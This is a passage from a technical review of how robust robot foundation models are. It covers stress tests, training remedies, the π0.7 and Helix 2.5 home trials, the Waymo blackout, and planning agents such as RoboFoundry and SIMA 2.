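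Turning the main camera by up to two degrees left that average unchanged, but 8 of the 80 pairs had different outcomes, with four successes becoming failures and four failures becoming successes. Dimming the lights to 40% of normal strength lowered the average by only 2.5 points but changed 18 outcomes. The policy was probably close to failing in many rollouts, so a slight difference in the images could change the result either way. The failures that became successes do not mean that dimmer light helps.

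Larger changes had clearer effects. Success fell by 18.8 points when the camera turned by up to six degrees but by 13.8 points when it turned by up to ten, so a bigger change was not always worse. Moving the robot's base lowered success by up to 26.3 points. Strong blur reduced success to zero.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how far the robot got through the task. Slight blur and camera rotation with a six-degree limit each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Of the rollouts that slight blur turned into failures, 36.4% failed before completing any part of the task, compared with 19.0% for camera rotation. With strong blur, the figure was 100%. An engineer would probably respond differently to a robot that cannot start than to one that fails on the last step, even if their success rates are equal.

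In a real home, several things usually differ at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 rollouts per pair. It succeeded in 85.8% of rollouts with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 49% of rollouts with both, but it succeeded in only 37.7%. Twelve of the 15 pairs showed a statistically significant interaction, so tests of one change at a time tend to overstate how well a robot will cope with several.

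Xiao and colleagues went further by combining up to eight changes. They scored a model 100 if it kept all of its original success and 0 if it kept none.

| Combination | Average of 12 models | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two changes: noisy movements and a new starting pose | 16.5 | 43.0 | 52.4 |
| Four changes, including object size and camera height | 8.5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| Eight changes, including lighting, background and hidden parts of the image | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

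These scores are low partly because the researchers looked for combinations that badly affected two strong models without reducing both to zero. The table therefore shows results under difficult conditions, not typical ones. A model's rank also depends on the combination. X-VLA coped best with the first and was among the worst with the other two.

### Tasks that are hard before anything changes

Robustness to change matters less if a robot often fails in normal conditions. Wang and colleagues considered 16 household tasks from RoboCasa365, a large collection of simulated tasks, and kept the four that GR00T N1.5 completed at least 12 times out of 20. Of two other public models, one succeeded once in 40 attempts and the other twice, too rarely to be worth testing under changed conditions.

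Stronger models have since raised the scores. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that the VLA of the same name succeeded in 57.6% of rollouts on RoboCasa365, compared with a previous best of 46.6%. It also raised the best average score on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, from 13.07 to 20.07. Xiaomi Robotics had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings of people using handheld grippers in homes, shops, factories and outdoors.

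### Three ways to repair the weaknesses

Researchers have tried to make robot foundation models more robust by adding more varied demonstrations, training with reinforcement learning, or breaking the correlation between shortcut cues and the right action. The gains below come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Added training | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
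| Varied views, lighting, backgrounds, wording, noise and clutter | Moved camera | 37.2 |
| The same | New starting pose | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation (RL-Co) | Four real tasks, two models | 24 and 20 |
| One change at a time | Four changes at once | 10.9 |
| Four changes at once | Four changes at once | 31.8 |
| Moved objects, new wording and new combinations of steps | New scenarios | 72.4 |

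#### Varied demonstrations

Fei and colleagues replayed recorded actions in altered scenes and kept the attempts that succeeded, producing more than 20,000 varied demonstrations without new human effort. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on these demonstrations raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%.

With a new starting pose, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The gain was small because the new demonstrations included no changed starting poses or displaced targets. They were made by replaying old actions, which works only if those actions are still correct. The camera result shows that a model can learn to handle a range of views, but not that it will cope with views far outside that range, because the training views differed from the test views by only five degrees.

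Xiao and colleagues found that it also matters whether changes occur together in the training data. They fine-tuned π0.5 on scenes with four simultaneous changes, then tested it on new scenes with the same four. Its score rose by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 after training on a larger set of LIBERO-Plus demonstrations with one change each. The comparison favours their data, which contained the same combination of changes as the test, and there were only 11 test scenes. Still, the result fits the finding that pairs of changes harm performance more than their separate effects predict.

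#### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Practice in unchanged conditions may not make a policy more robust. RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 58.3% of rollouts with a moved camera and 36.7% with a new starting pose in tests by Fei and colleagues. OpenVLA-OFT's success rates were almost the same, at 59.7% and 37.2%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning can even make a policy more brittle, by fitting it too closely to the conditions it practises in. Their method adds noise to the images and movements during practice. It also uses two penalties, which they derive from a bound on how far the policy's expected reward J(π) can fall below an expert's, J(π*):

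J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C · H · L_r · L_f^H · (ε₀ + Σδ_i + λε_s + σ√d)

H is the number of steps, and L_f is the largest factor by which a small deviation can grow in one step. L_r describes how quickly the reward changes, and C is a constant. In the brackets, ε₀ is the policy's error before practice, and δ_i is how much the policy changes at training update i. λε_s is the policy's sensitivity to its observations times the size of the observation noise, and σ√d is the effect of noise in d dimensions of movement.

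Training cannot remove the movement noise, but it can reduce λ and δ_i through a penalty on each. The first penalty grows when a slight change in the observation sharply alters the probability of an action, and the second grows when an update shifts the policy's average action too far. Both penalties matter more in long tasks, where deviations can compound as they do in behaviour cloning.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method handles such disturbances significantly better than earlier methods. The reasoning behind it applies better to blur and sensor noise than to a camera moved to the other side of the table, because the first penalty controls only the response to small changes. A penalty that is too strong could also do harm, since a policy that hardly reacts to its images will not adjust when a mug has moved.

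In RL-Co, a co-training method by Shi, Chen and colleagues, the model practises in a simulator while it continues to learn from real demonstrations. Its gains were measured on real robots, which makes them more persuasive than gains in simulation.

#### Breaking the shortcuts

A model that has memorised where the soup is needs demonstrations with the soup in other places, because changing the lighting alone is not enough. To test new scenarios, Xiao and colleagues moved either the target or a nearby reference object by one to five centimetres, reworded instructions, and built tasks that combined several skills. People recorded these demonstrations by steering the simulated arm, so the movements could change with the scene, which is not possible when replaying old actions.

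π0.5 improved by 72.4 points on average. It gained 83.0 points on spatial tasks and 78.0 on understanding instructions, but only 32.4 on tasks that combine skills. These gains rest on six test scenarios, or about one for each ability, and the researchers had chosen scenarios in which every model initially failed. The result is good evidence that π0.5 can learn to use positions and instructions when the training data require it, but weak evidence about how far that skill extends. An object displaced by 20 centimetres, or a goal that no demonstration resembles, would be a harder test.

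## Robots in new homes and changed surroundings

Benchmarks include only the changes their designers anticipated, but a home new to the robot may differ from its training in several ways that nobody has listed beforehand, such as the lighting, the height of the bed and the stiffness of the drawers. In 2026 two companies published trials of robot foundation models in such homes. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7, a successor to π0.5, and Figure tested Helix 2.5, which controls a humanoid.

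### Learning from good and bad recordings

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) credit the model's results mainly to how they describe its training data. Like earlier models, π0.7 learned from careful demonstrations, but it also learned from failed and clumsy attempts, videos of people, and recordings of earlier models working on their own. Imitating such a mixture normally makes a policy worse, because it copies the mistakes too.

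The remedy is to label how each recording went. Every training example comes with a prompt, which can include these parts:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables |
| Current step | Pick up the peeler |
| Speed | 8,000 time steps for the whole recording |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 |
| Mistake in this part of the recording | No |
| Control mode | Commands to the joints, not to the gripper's position |
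| Subgoal images | What the cameras should show a few seconds later |

If C stands for the whole prompt, the model learns π(A | o, C) instead of π(A | o). In an invented example, 40% of the recordings of a robot lifting a plate have top marks. The gripper takes the plate by the rim in 95% of those recordings and in 45% of the rest. A model trained without quality labels learns to take the rim 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 65% of the time. A model trained with labels does so 95% of the time when the prompt asks for top quality. If the company then adds poor recordings until only 20% have top marks, the rate falls to 55% without labels and stays at 95% with them. The poor recordings still have some use, since they show what plates look like and where they end up after a bad grasp.

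When the robot is working, the prompt always asks for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a speed close to that of the fastest 15% of recordings. The software can also exaggerate the effect of these labels. At each flow-matching step, it moves the actions in the direction

∇log π(A | o, C) + β[∇log π(A | o, C) − ∇log π(A | o, C₀)]

where C₀ is the prompt without the labels and β is between 1.3 and 2.2. The part in square brackets pushes the actions away from what the model would do if it knew nothing about the quality of the recording.

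To test the labels, the researchers took recordings of human operators steering robots to fold T-shirts and shorts, and ranked the recordings by speed and quality. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without labels. Models trained with labels kept improving as the researchers added lower-ranked recordings, but the extra recordings could make a model trained without labels worse.

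A second test measured the effect of variety in the training data. The researchers trained one model without the 20% of the data that covered the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short tasks that nobody had deliberately recorded, even though both had the same amount of data.

### Pictures of the next step

The subgoal images come from a separate image generator with 14 billion parameters. It uses the current camera views and the next step to draw what the cameras should show once the robot has finished that step. A picture can show how to hold the handle, which an instruction such as "open the fridge door" leaves out. The generator also learned from images on the web, so it can draw scenes that are missing from the robot recordings.

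With a subgoal image, the model only has to infer the movement that leads from one picture to another. This makes training much faster, and the researchers included such images in only 25% of the examples. Some of these images were generated instead of being real camera frames, which prepared π0.7 for the generator's imperfections.

Generating a new set of images takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The generator starts a new set when the step changes or after four seconds. π0.7 plans again after every 15 or 25 actions, or every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on most of the robots, so it can react to a slipping plate before the next images arrive.

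π0.5 had little memory, but π0.7 can also receive up to six past frames from each camera, taken one second apart. The researchers tested this memory with tasks such as placing three mugs on a coffee machine one after another. These tasks require the robot to keep count, but not to work out why something went wrong.

### Unfamiliar rooms and reversed habits

The trial in new rooms used four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in sequence, such as to put items away, use the furniture or wipe up a spill. π0.7 followed significantly more instructions than π0.5 or π0.6, and Ai and colleagues describe its success rate as high.

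Across all experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. These ranges come from different tasks, so the difference between them is not an adaptation gap. Scores for single instructions also make a robot look more dependable than scores for whole chores do. If a robot follows each of five instructions 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes all five about 33% of the time.

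The researchers also tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that contradicted its training. Failure to follow instructions was a serious weakness in the stress tests, where one model fetched soup when told to fetch butter. In Physical Intelligence's training recordings of table clearing, rubbish goes into the bin and dishes go into a tub. In one test, the robot had to do the reverse, putting seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. In another, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave.

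π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors on both tasks. For the trip from microwave to fridge, the subgoal images were essential. The image generator could presumably draw a plate in a fridge without having seen a robot put one there, and the picture then outweighed the habit.

These results show that the scene does not always determine what a VLA does, but they come from two tasks that the developer chose. The robot had also already learned most of the movements, such as opening the fridge and picking up a plate. The change was in the goal, and a person told the robot about it.

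### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar pair of arms

Most of the company's folding recordings come from a light robot with two small arms. The researchers ran π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and designed for industry. π0.7 had learned other tasks on these arms, but the company had never recorded them folding laundry.

With the help of subgoal images, π0.7 folded a T-shirt successfully in 80% of attempts and completed 85.6% of the task on average. Ten of the company's most experienced operators made three attempts each, steering the same arms by remote control without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average. With 30 human attempts, the operators' success rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so π0.7 might be noticeably better or worse than they were. The operators also had to use awkward equipment, so the test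 doesn't show how π0.7 compares with people folding shirts by hand.

The heavier arms needed different movements. On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the way those arms are mounted. In another task, the small robot held a grocery bag open with one arm and put shirts inside with the other. With a single UR5e arm, which was tall enough to reach over the bag, π0.7 dropped the shirts in from above. In both tasks, the model went beyond invariance by changing its movements to suit a new body. But the arms stayed the same throughout each attempt, so the model did not have to discover a change partway through.

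### Matching the specialists

In Toyota's comparison, broad training helped mainly after fine-tuning on the task. Ai and colleagues compared a single π0.7 model with separate versions of π0.6, each trained with reinforcement learning on one task: making espresso, building cardboard boxes or one of two kinds of laundry folding. Without fine-tuning, π0.7 succeeded about as often as these specialists and completed more boxes and difficult items of laundry per hour. It also performed nearly as well as specialists fine-tuned on demonstrations of tasks such as peeling vegetables and slicing a courgette.

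π0.7 had an advantage here, because its training data included recordings of the specialists at work. A version without the recordings of models' own attempts did worse on all four of the espresso, box and laundry tasks, and so did a version without the labels. Part of π0.7's skill is therefore a compressed copy of what the specialists learned. The comparison shows that one broad model can hold many specialised skills, but not that the company could have skipped training the specialists.

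### The dispute over the air fryer

The most contested result is in *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model of that name. The company had not recorded any robot loading food into an air fryer. Given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish.

π0.7 did much better when a person talked it through the task. Ai and colleagues show five commands: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in, and close the fryer. Earlier models did very poorly even with this coaching. The company then used the coaching sessions to train a planner that issues the commands itself. With this planner, π0.7 did about as well on its own as it had with a coach, and nobody had to steer the robot's arms to produce new demonstrations.

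The company also searched its training data for air fryers and found two of its own recordings, one of a robot pushing the basket in and one labelled as moving the basket along the counter. It also found some footage in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company describes all of these as quite different from what the robot did in the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees, because the DROID video shows a robot arm opening the fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The article compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where a test question, or something very like it, appears in the training text.

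Ai and colleagues concede that in such a large dataset it is hard to tell which tasks are really new, and that π0.7 may be "remixing" skills from other situations. They argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known pieces in new ways. They also argue that whether a task is really new makes little practical difference, because either way a person can ask for it without first collecting data.

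The two explanations make different predictions about the next appliance, though the reply is reasonable for someone who only wants to cook a sweet potato. If π0.7 can freely combine opening, picking up and putting in, it should manage a pressure cooker that appears in none of its data. If it needs a recording as similar to the task as the one with the bottle, it will fail with many appliances. Retraining the model without the air-fryer recordings would help show which explanation is right. The researchers' closest experiment was their test of varied data, but they removed a fifth of all the recordings and measured other tasks.

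Coaching also gave π0.7 a plan to follow. The coached attempts are good evidence that it can carry out simple steps with an unfamiliar appliance, but the unaided attempt suggests that it could not yet work out and complete the whole sequence.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Figure's trial had fewer tasks but stricter scoring. In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work in them without any new training. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the scoring rules, which Figure fixed before the trial began:

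| Task | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Every towel folded, with its four corners within an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel |
| Make a bed | Pillows and both corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, with the cover smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

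The robot got no credit for partly completing a task, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety reasons. Figure used one fixed version of the model for each task in all 30 homes, and did not use results from the trial to choose it. Figure also set the test objects aside in advance. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these objects appeared in the data used to teach the three tasks.

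Figure chose these tasks because each requires a robot to see, move around, handle objects and coordinate its whole body at the same time, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. As the article explains, "zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new, but Helix 2.5 had learned all three chores from data collected elsewhere. The trial therefore did not test the harder case in which an owner asks for a chore the company did not prepare for.

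#### What pretraining added

Before learning the chores, Helix 2.5 trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. In a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, Levi reports that people record these videos with a phone app and wearable cameras, and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes every second. That is roughly 350,000 hours a week, more than the 270,000 hours of manipulation data that Generalist AI had collected in total by November 2025.

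Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a policy that had the same design and learned the chores from the same data, but started from random weights. In blind evaluations, Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of attempts and the policy without Index in 9%. The Kommersant column reports 237 successes in 420 attempts for Helix 2.5 and a rate of 8.3% for the other policy. Attempts in the same home are not independent, so the usual margin of error of about 5 points is too narrow, but the 47-point gap is too large to be chance.

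All-or-nothing scoring makes a difference in skill look larger. Suppose a robot has to pick up 14 toys and has the same chance of success with each. With a success rate of about 96% per toy, it would clear the room 56% of the time, but with a rate of about 84%, it would do so only 9% of the time. The all-or-nothing score is still more useful to an owner who wants a tidy room, and it shows how much reliability a long chore requires.

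Like Toyota's comparison, this one changes only the earlier training. Figure tested both policies in unfamiliar homes, so the experiment measures what Index added there, not how much performance the robot lost by leaving familiar surroundings. It also doesn't include a policy built on a vision-language model, which is how Figure made the previous version, Helix 02. Helix 02 depended on data from the places where it would later work, but Figure changed more than the pretraining between the two versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The trial is strong evidence that videos of people can make a robot more robust, but it doesn't test whether they do so better than text and images from the web.

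Figure also reports that the robot recovered from its own mistakes without help, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. The success rate does not separate attempts with such recoveries from those that went smoothly. Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes, an average of 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so the video can show only some of them at normal speed.

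### Where robots already do useful work

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the state of robotics for the research organisation Epoch AI in February, before either trial. It found that developers rarely show that a robot can cope with new objects, places or tasks without much retraining, an ability known as transfer. It advises readers not to assume transfer unless a developer has demonstrated it.

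Robots that already handled objects commercially worked mostly in controlled settings. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers, and roboticists told the reviewers that such systems are more than 99% reliable. Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows warehouse items in an area closed to people, and calls for human help in the rare cases it cannot handle. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels were folded acceptably, but towels for such clients vary little.

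BMW's trial of an earlier Figure humanoid fits the same pattern. Over ten months in 2025, the robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts at a factory in South Carolina. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage. Much of the robot's reliability in such places comes from changing the surroundings to suit it.

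Rivière and Denain rated each task on a scale from early research to full commercial use. The table compares five of their ratings for household tasks with the later results.

| Household task | Rating in February 2026 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Validated in the laboratory | Helix 2.5 folded unfamiliar towels in unfamiliar homes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | Helix 2.5 made beds and picked up toys in unfamiliar homes |
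| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the laboratory | π0.7 followed instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in the laboratory | π0.7 lifted the bag out of an indoor bin and fitted a new one |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | π0.7 loaded an air fryer with coaching |

Later results have made three of the review's judgements out of date. Rivière and Denain saw no sign that Figure's tidying would transfer to new places, but the 30-home trial has now shown that it can. They wrote that no robot had removed a rubbish bag from an indoor bin. π0.7 has since done so, though its task ended with the old bag on the floor rather than in an outdoor bin. They also wrote that foundation models still needed fine-tuning for the best performance on hard tasks, but π0.7 matched fine-tuned models on several such tasks without it. Fine-tuning is still part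 of how others use these models, however. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside users, who can fine-tune them for their own robots.

The review's main conclusion still holds. Rivière and Denain estimate that a large consumer market would open up if a robot costing about $20,000 could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. Helix 2.5's 56% is well below 90%, as is π0.7's 60–80% on new tasks. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved, according to Market Business News.

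Companies can sell less reliable robots if people are ready to help. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, and owners will be able to book an expert to supervise it remotely when a task is unfamiliar or complicated. The expert can notice changes and replan where the robot cannot yet do so, but only if someone is available and the connection works.

### A familiar city without traffic lights

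Robots that only have to get from place to place are further ahead than those that handle objects. Rivière and Denain call navigation the most mature ability they reviewed, partly because a small error in position rarely matters. Their main example is driverless taxis, though they note that some of these taxi services rely on human monitoring.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city, on streets they drove every day. Fortune (2025) describes videos of the cars at traffic lights that had gone dark. Some stopped before the junction with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve round them. Waymo paused the service that day.

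Waymo said its robotaxis' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to (O'Kane, *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*, 2025). That rule should have kept the cars moving. Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark lights (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025).

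The blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) argues that broken traffic lights should be routine for a driverless car, and that the incident exposed the danger of cars losing contact with the remote staff who support them. Robustness tests usually count each attempt separately, but a blackout affects a whole fleet at once. A single staff member can cope when one car in 300 needs help, but if 100 cars need help in the same minute, most have to wait, even if each car is as capable as before.

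Stopping is sensible for one car that is unsure what to do, but when many cars stop at busy junctions, they block the road and change the surroundings for everyone else, including other driverless cars. The incident cannot show whether broader training would have helped, because a car that has to wait for remote help may stall however it learned to drive.

Three days after the blackout, Waymo announced a software update to help its cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". Because engineers made this fix in response to the blackout, the cars will be better prepared for the next power cut, but not necessarily for other kinds of disruption.

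## Agents that plan, check and adapt while acting

When a driverless taxi stops at a dark traffic light and waits for remote staff, a person decides what it should do next. A foundation model could in principle make that decision using its general knowledge of how people handle such problems. To use that knowledge, an agent has to compare the result of each action with what it expected and make a new plan when the two differ.

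### One pass through the loop

Suppose the table-clearing robot also has to wipe the table, and someone has taken the sponge from its usual place beside the sink. In this invented case, a full response has five steps:

1. Plan: the planner splits the job into going to the sink, picking up the sponge and wiping. It also notes the expected result of each step, such as a gripper holding something about 6 centimetres wide.
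2. Act: the controller moves the arm to the usual place and closes the gripper.
3. Detect the failure: the gripper's fingers close completely, so they are holding nothing. A planner that simply ticked off "pick up the sponge" would go on to rub the table with an empty gripper.
4. Diagnose: the robot looks again to find out why the gripper is empty.
5. Replan: the planner chooses new steps that fit the cause.

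Diagnosis matters because several causes produce the same empty gripper.

| Cause | What a second look shows | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper missed | The sponge is still beside the sink | Grasp again from another angle |
| The sponge slipped out | The sponge is in the sink | Pick it up from there |
| Something is in the way | A pan stands in front of the sponge | Move the pan first |
| The sponge is gone | The worktop is empty | Search for it, or use a cloth |

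Repeating the original grasp can work only in the first case, but agents often repeat it anyway. *RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent run by GPT-5.5 that had to move every cleanser from the sink to the sofa in a simulated home. When it tried to pick one up, the simulator returned a message that the object was not near. The agent retried the same action until the task failed. It had enough information to detect the failure but did not address the cause.

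After a change to its written instructions, the agent completed its task: it went to a table, picked up the cleanser and took it to the sofa. Under the new instructions, it had to plan only one or two actions at a time, look again after moving, and trust the simulator's message over an image in which the object seemed close. After a "not near" failure, it had to move before trying again. None of the new rules mentioned cleansers or sofas, so they could also help with other tasks.

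A new plan can also be wrong, so *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes checking it before the robot moves. If a warehouse corridor were blocked, a language model would rewrite the task description and generate a small program that models the changed building. Verification software would then test the program against requirements such as avoiding collisions. The paper sets out a research agenda, and the proposed system has not been tested.

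### SayCan, Inner Monologue and Voyager

Three systems from 2022 and 2023 introduced much of this loop. Google's SayCan (2022) addressed planning. A language model may know that a sponge is good for a spill without knowing whether the robot can reach one. SayCan therefore gave the model a fixed list of skills and scored each of them as

score = p(skill is useful | instruction) × p(skill will succeed | current state)

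The language model supplied the first probability, and a separate network trained on robot experience supplied the second. With no sponge in view, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "go to the cupboard" 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot would go to the cupboard. After the robot tried each skill, SayCan scored the list again. But it recorded the skill as done even if the robot had failed, so the language model received no direct report of the failure.

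Inner Monologue, also from Google in 2022, added feedback to the planner's input. After each skill, other models produced short messages stating whether the skill had worked and which objects were in view. A person could also answer the planner's questions. The planner could then respond to a failed grasp by trying again or choosing something else.

Voyager (2023) added a lasting store of solutions. GPT-4 wrote short programs to carry out tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as making a tool. It revised each program using error messages and information about the game, and a separate GPT-4 call judged whether the task was complete. Voyager saved the programs that passed for use in later tasks, without changing the model's weights. It received the state of the game as text and acted through ready-made commands, so it avoided most of the difficulties of seeing and moving.

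### Where the loop breaks

#### Undetected failures

A robot that has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step of a five-step chore completes the chore in only 33% of attempts if it never checks its work. If it detects every failure and can retry each step once, its success rate per step rises to 96%, and it completes the chore 82% of the time. If it detects only half of its failures, it completes the chore 53% of the time. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes a second try is as likely to work as the first, when a failed try can make the step harder, for example by knocking a sponge behind the sink.

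An agent can also fail to recognise that a step has worked. In another simulated task described by Liang and colleagues, a robot had to put cookies in a microwave and later do the same with popcorn, but it kept going back to pick up the cookies. Under the revised instructions, the planner had to judge progress mainly from the latest image, move on if a step looked complete, and not treat an attempted command as proof of success. The robot then went on to the popcorn, and the share of stages it completed rose from 50% to 75%.

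#### Missing skills

An agent that makes a sensible new plan must also be able to carry it out. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes a test in which ordinary Gemini models played ten games and research simulations using a keyboard and mouse. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even though the researchers had worked hard on the prompts. These models could describe how to chop down a tree, but they lacked the practised control to do it.

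#### Plans that arrive too late

Larger models usually reason better but take longer to respond. The SIMA Team built its agent on Flash-Lite for this reason, and kept the agent's memory of recent events short. In one setup, Gemini Pro processes the recent video at intervals and sends instructions to the faster agent. Many robots similarly combine a slow planner with a fast controller. The planner can respond slowly to a missing sponge, but a foot slipping on oil needs a correction within a fraction of a second. A fast controller such as Rapid Motor Adaptation can make that correction without a plan.

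### Changing the system around the model

Liang and colleagues measured how much an agent improves when everything except the foundation model can change. They used EmbodiedBench, a set of 1,128 simulated tasks in four groups. In two groups, ALFRED and Habitat, the agent chooses from named actions such as "pick up the newspaper". In the other two, it steers a robot through rooms or specifies an arm's movements.

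| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with RoboFoundry | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with RoboFoundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household planning (ALFRED) | 76.7% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Household planning (Habitat) | 64.0% | 88.7% | 75.3% | 86.7% |
| Navigation | 54.7% | 72.0% | 77.0% | 80.2% |
| Arm movements | 32.1% | 45.9% | 48.0% | 54.9% |
| Average | 56.9% | 72.7% | 71.9% | 78.0% |

With a better surrounding system, GPT-5.5 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra did on its own. Both models were still much better at choosing named actions than at specifying arm movements, which is consistent with the problem of missing skills.

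RoboFoundry keeps the model's instructions, worked examples and planning software in ordinary files that the model can edit. After a failure, the model reads the log and attributes the problem to one of six abilities: perceiving, reasoning, planning, saving memories, finding them or using them. It then edits the relevant file and tries the task again. If the edit works, RoboFoundry keeps it for that task.

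The model also tries to turn each successful edit into a general rule. It tests a rule by applying it to records of similar failures in other tasks and judging whether the resulting repairs would be at least as good as those that worked. It does not attempt those tasks again. The general rules seem to have helped, as GPT-5.5 averaged 72.7% with the full system and 65.5% with only task-specific edits.

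#### How much of the gain is adaptation

The 16-point gain partly reflects a tight limit on how much text the model could use. When the researchers raised the limit from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000, GPT-5.5 on its own improved to 63.4% and RoboFoundry scored 71.7%, which reduced the gain to 8.3 points. The higher limit did not help every model.

Some of the improvement also came from a few rules that happened to fit the benchmark. On Habitat tasks about spatial relations, GPT-5.5 rose from 32% to 100%, which accounts for almost half of its gain on Habitat. The same process raised GPT-6 Astra only from 38% to 42% on those tasks. A stronger model can score lower than a weaker one if its revisions don't include a useful rule.

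RoboFoundry developed its rules by practising on EmbodiedBench, and the main scores include those practice attempts. In a separate test, the researchers held out 50 tasks from each group. GPT-5.5's score on the held-out Habitat tasks levelled off at 74%, lower than its 88.7% in the main test, though the tasks were not the same.

Much of this learning happens between attempts, so a user might see the robot fail several times before it improves. In one trial, a real robot had to put nesting dolls together in order. In response to early failures, the system added checks on alignment and a record of completed steps. With RoboFoundry, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, counting the early failures. The same VLA, π0.5, succeeded in 3 of 10 without RoboFoundry. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out chance.

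#### Moved objects and new goals

LIBERO-Pro provides stronger evidence, because its moved objects and changed goals had defeated most VLAs in earlier tests. Liang and colleagues report success rates for six groups of such tasks, with 50 attempts per task. These are the averages:

| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 12.8% |
| CaP-Agent0, which writes programs to control the arm | 18.0% |
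| Harness VLA, in which a planner directs an unchanged VLA | 87.8% |
| RoboFoundry | 91.9% |
| RoboFoundry, given exact object positions | 98.7% |

RoboFoundry had ready-made tools for locating objects and planning arm movements, while π0.5 had to produce its movements directly from images. But CaP-Agent0 had the same tools and could also revise its programs after a failure, so neither advantage was enough alone. Giving RoboFoundry the exact positions of objects removed most of its remaining failures, which shows that they came largely from misjudging where objects were.

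A VLA that has learned to grasp a bowl may still fail when the bowl is in a new place or the goal changes. The Harness VLA result suggests that a planner can make much better use of the same skill by choosing what to grasp and checking the outcome.

### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite that Google DeepMind fine-tuned to play three-dimensional games. It takes the screen image as input and outputs key presses, mouse movements and text, including notes to itself. DeepMind trained it first on recordings of human play and on examples in which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue, then with reinforcement learning. In the games it was trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players.

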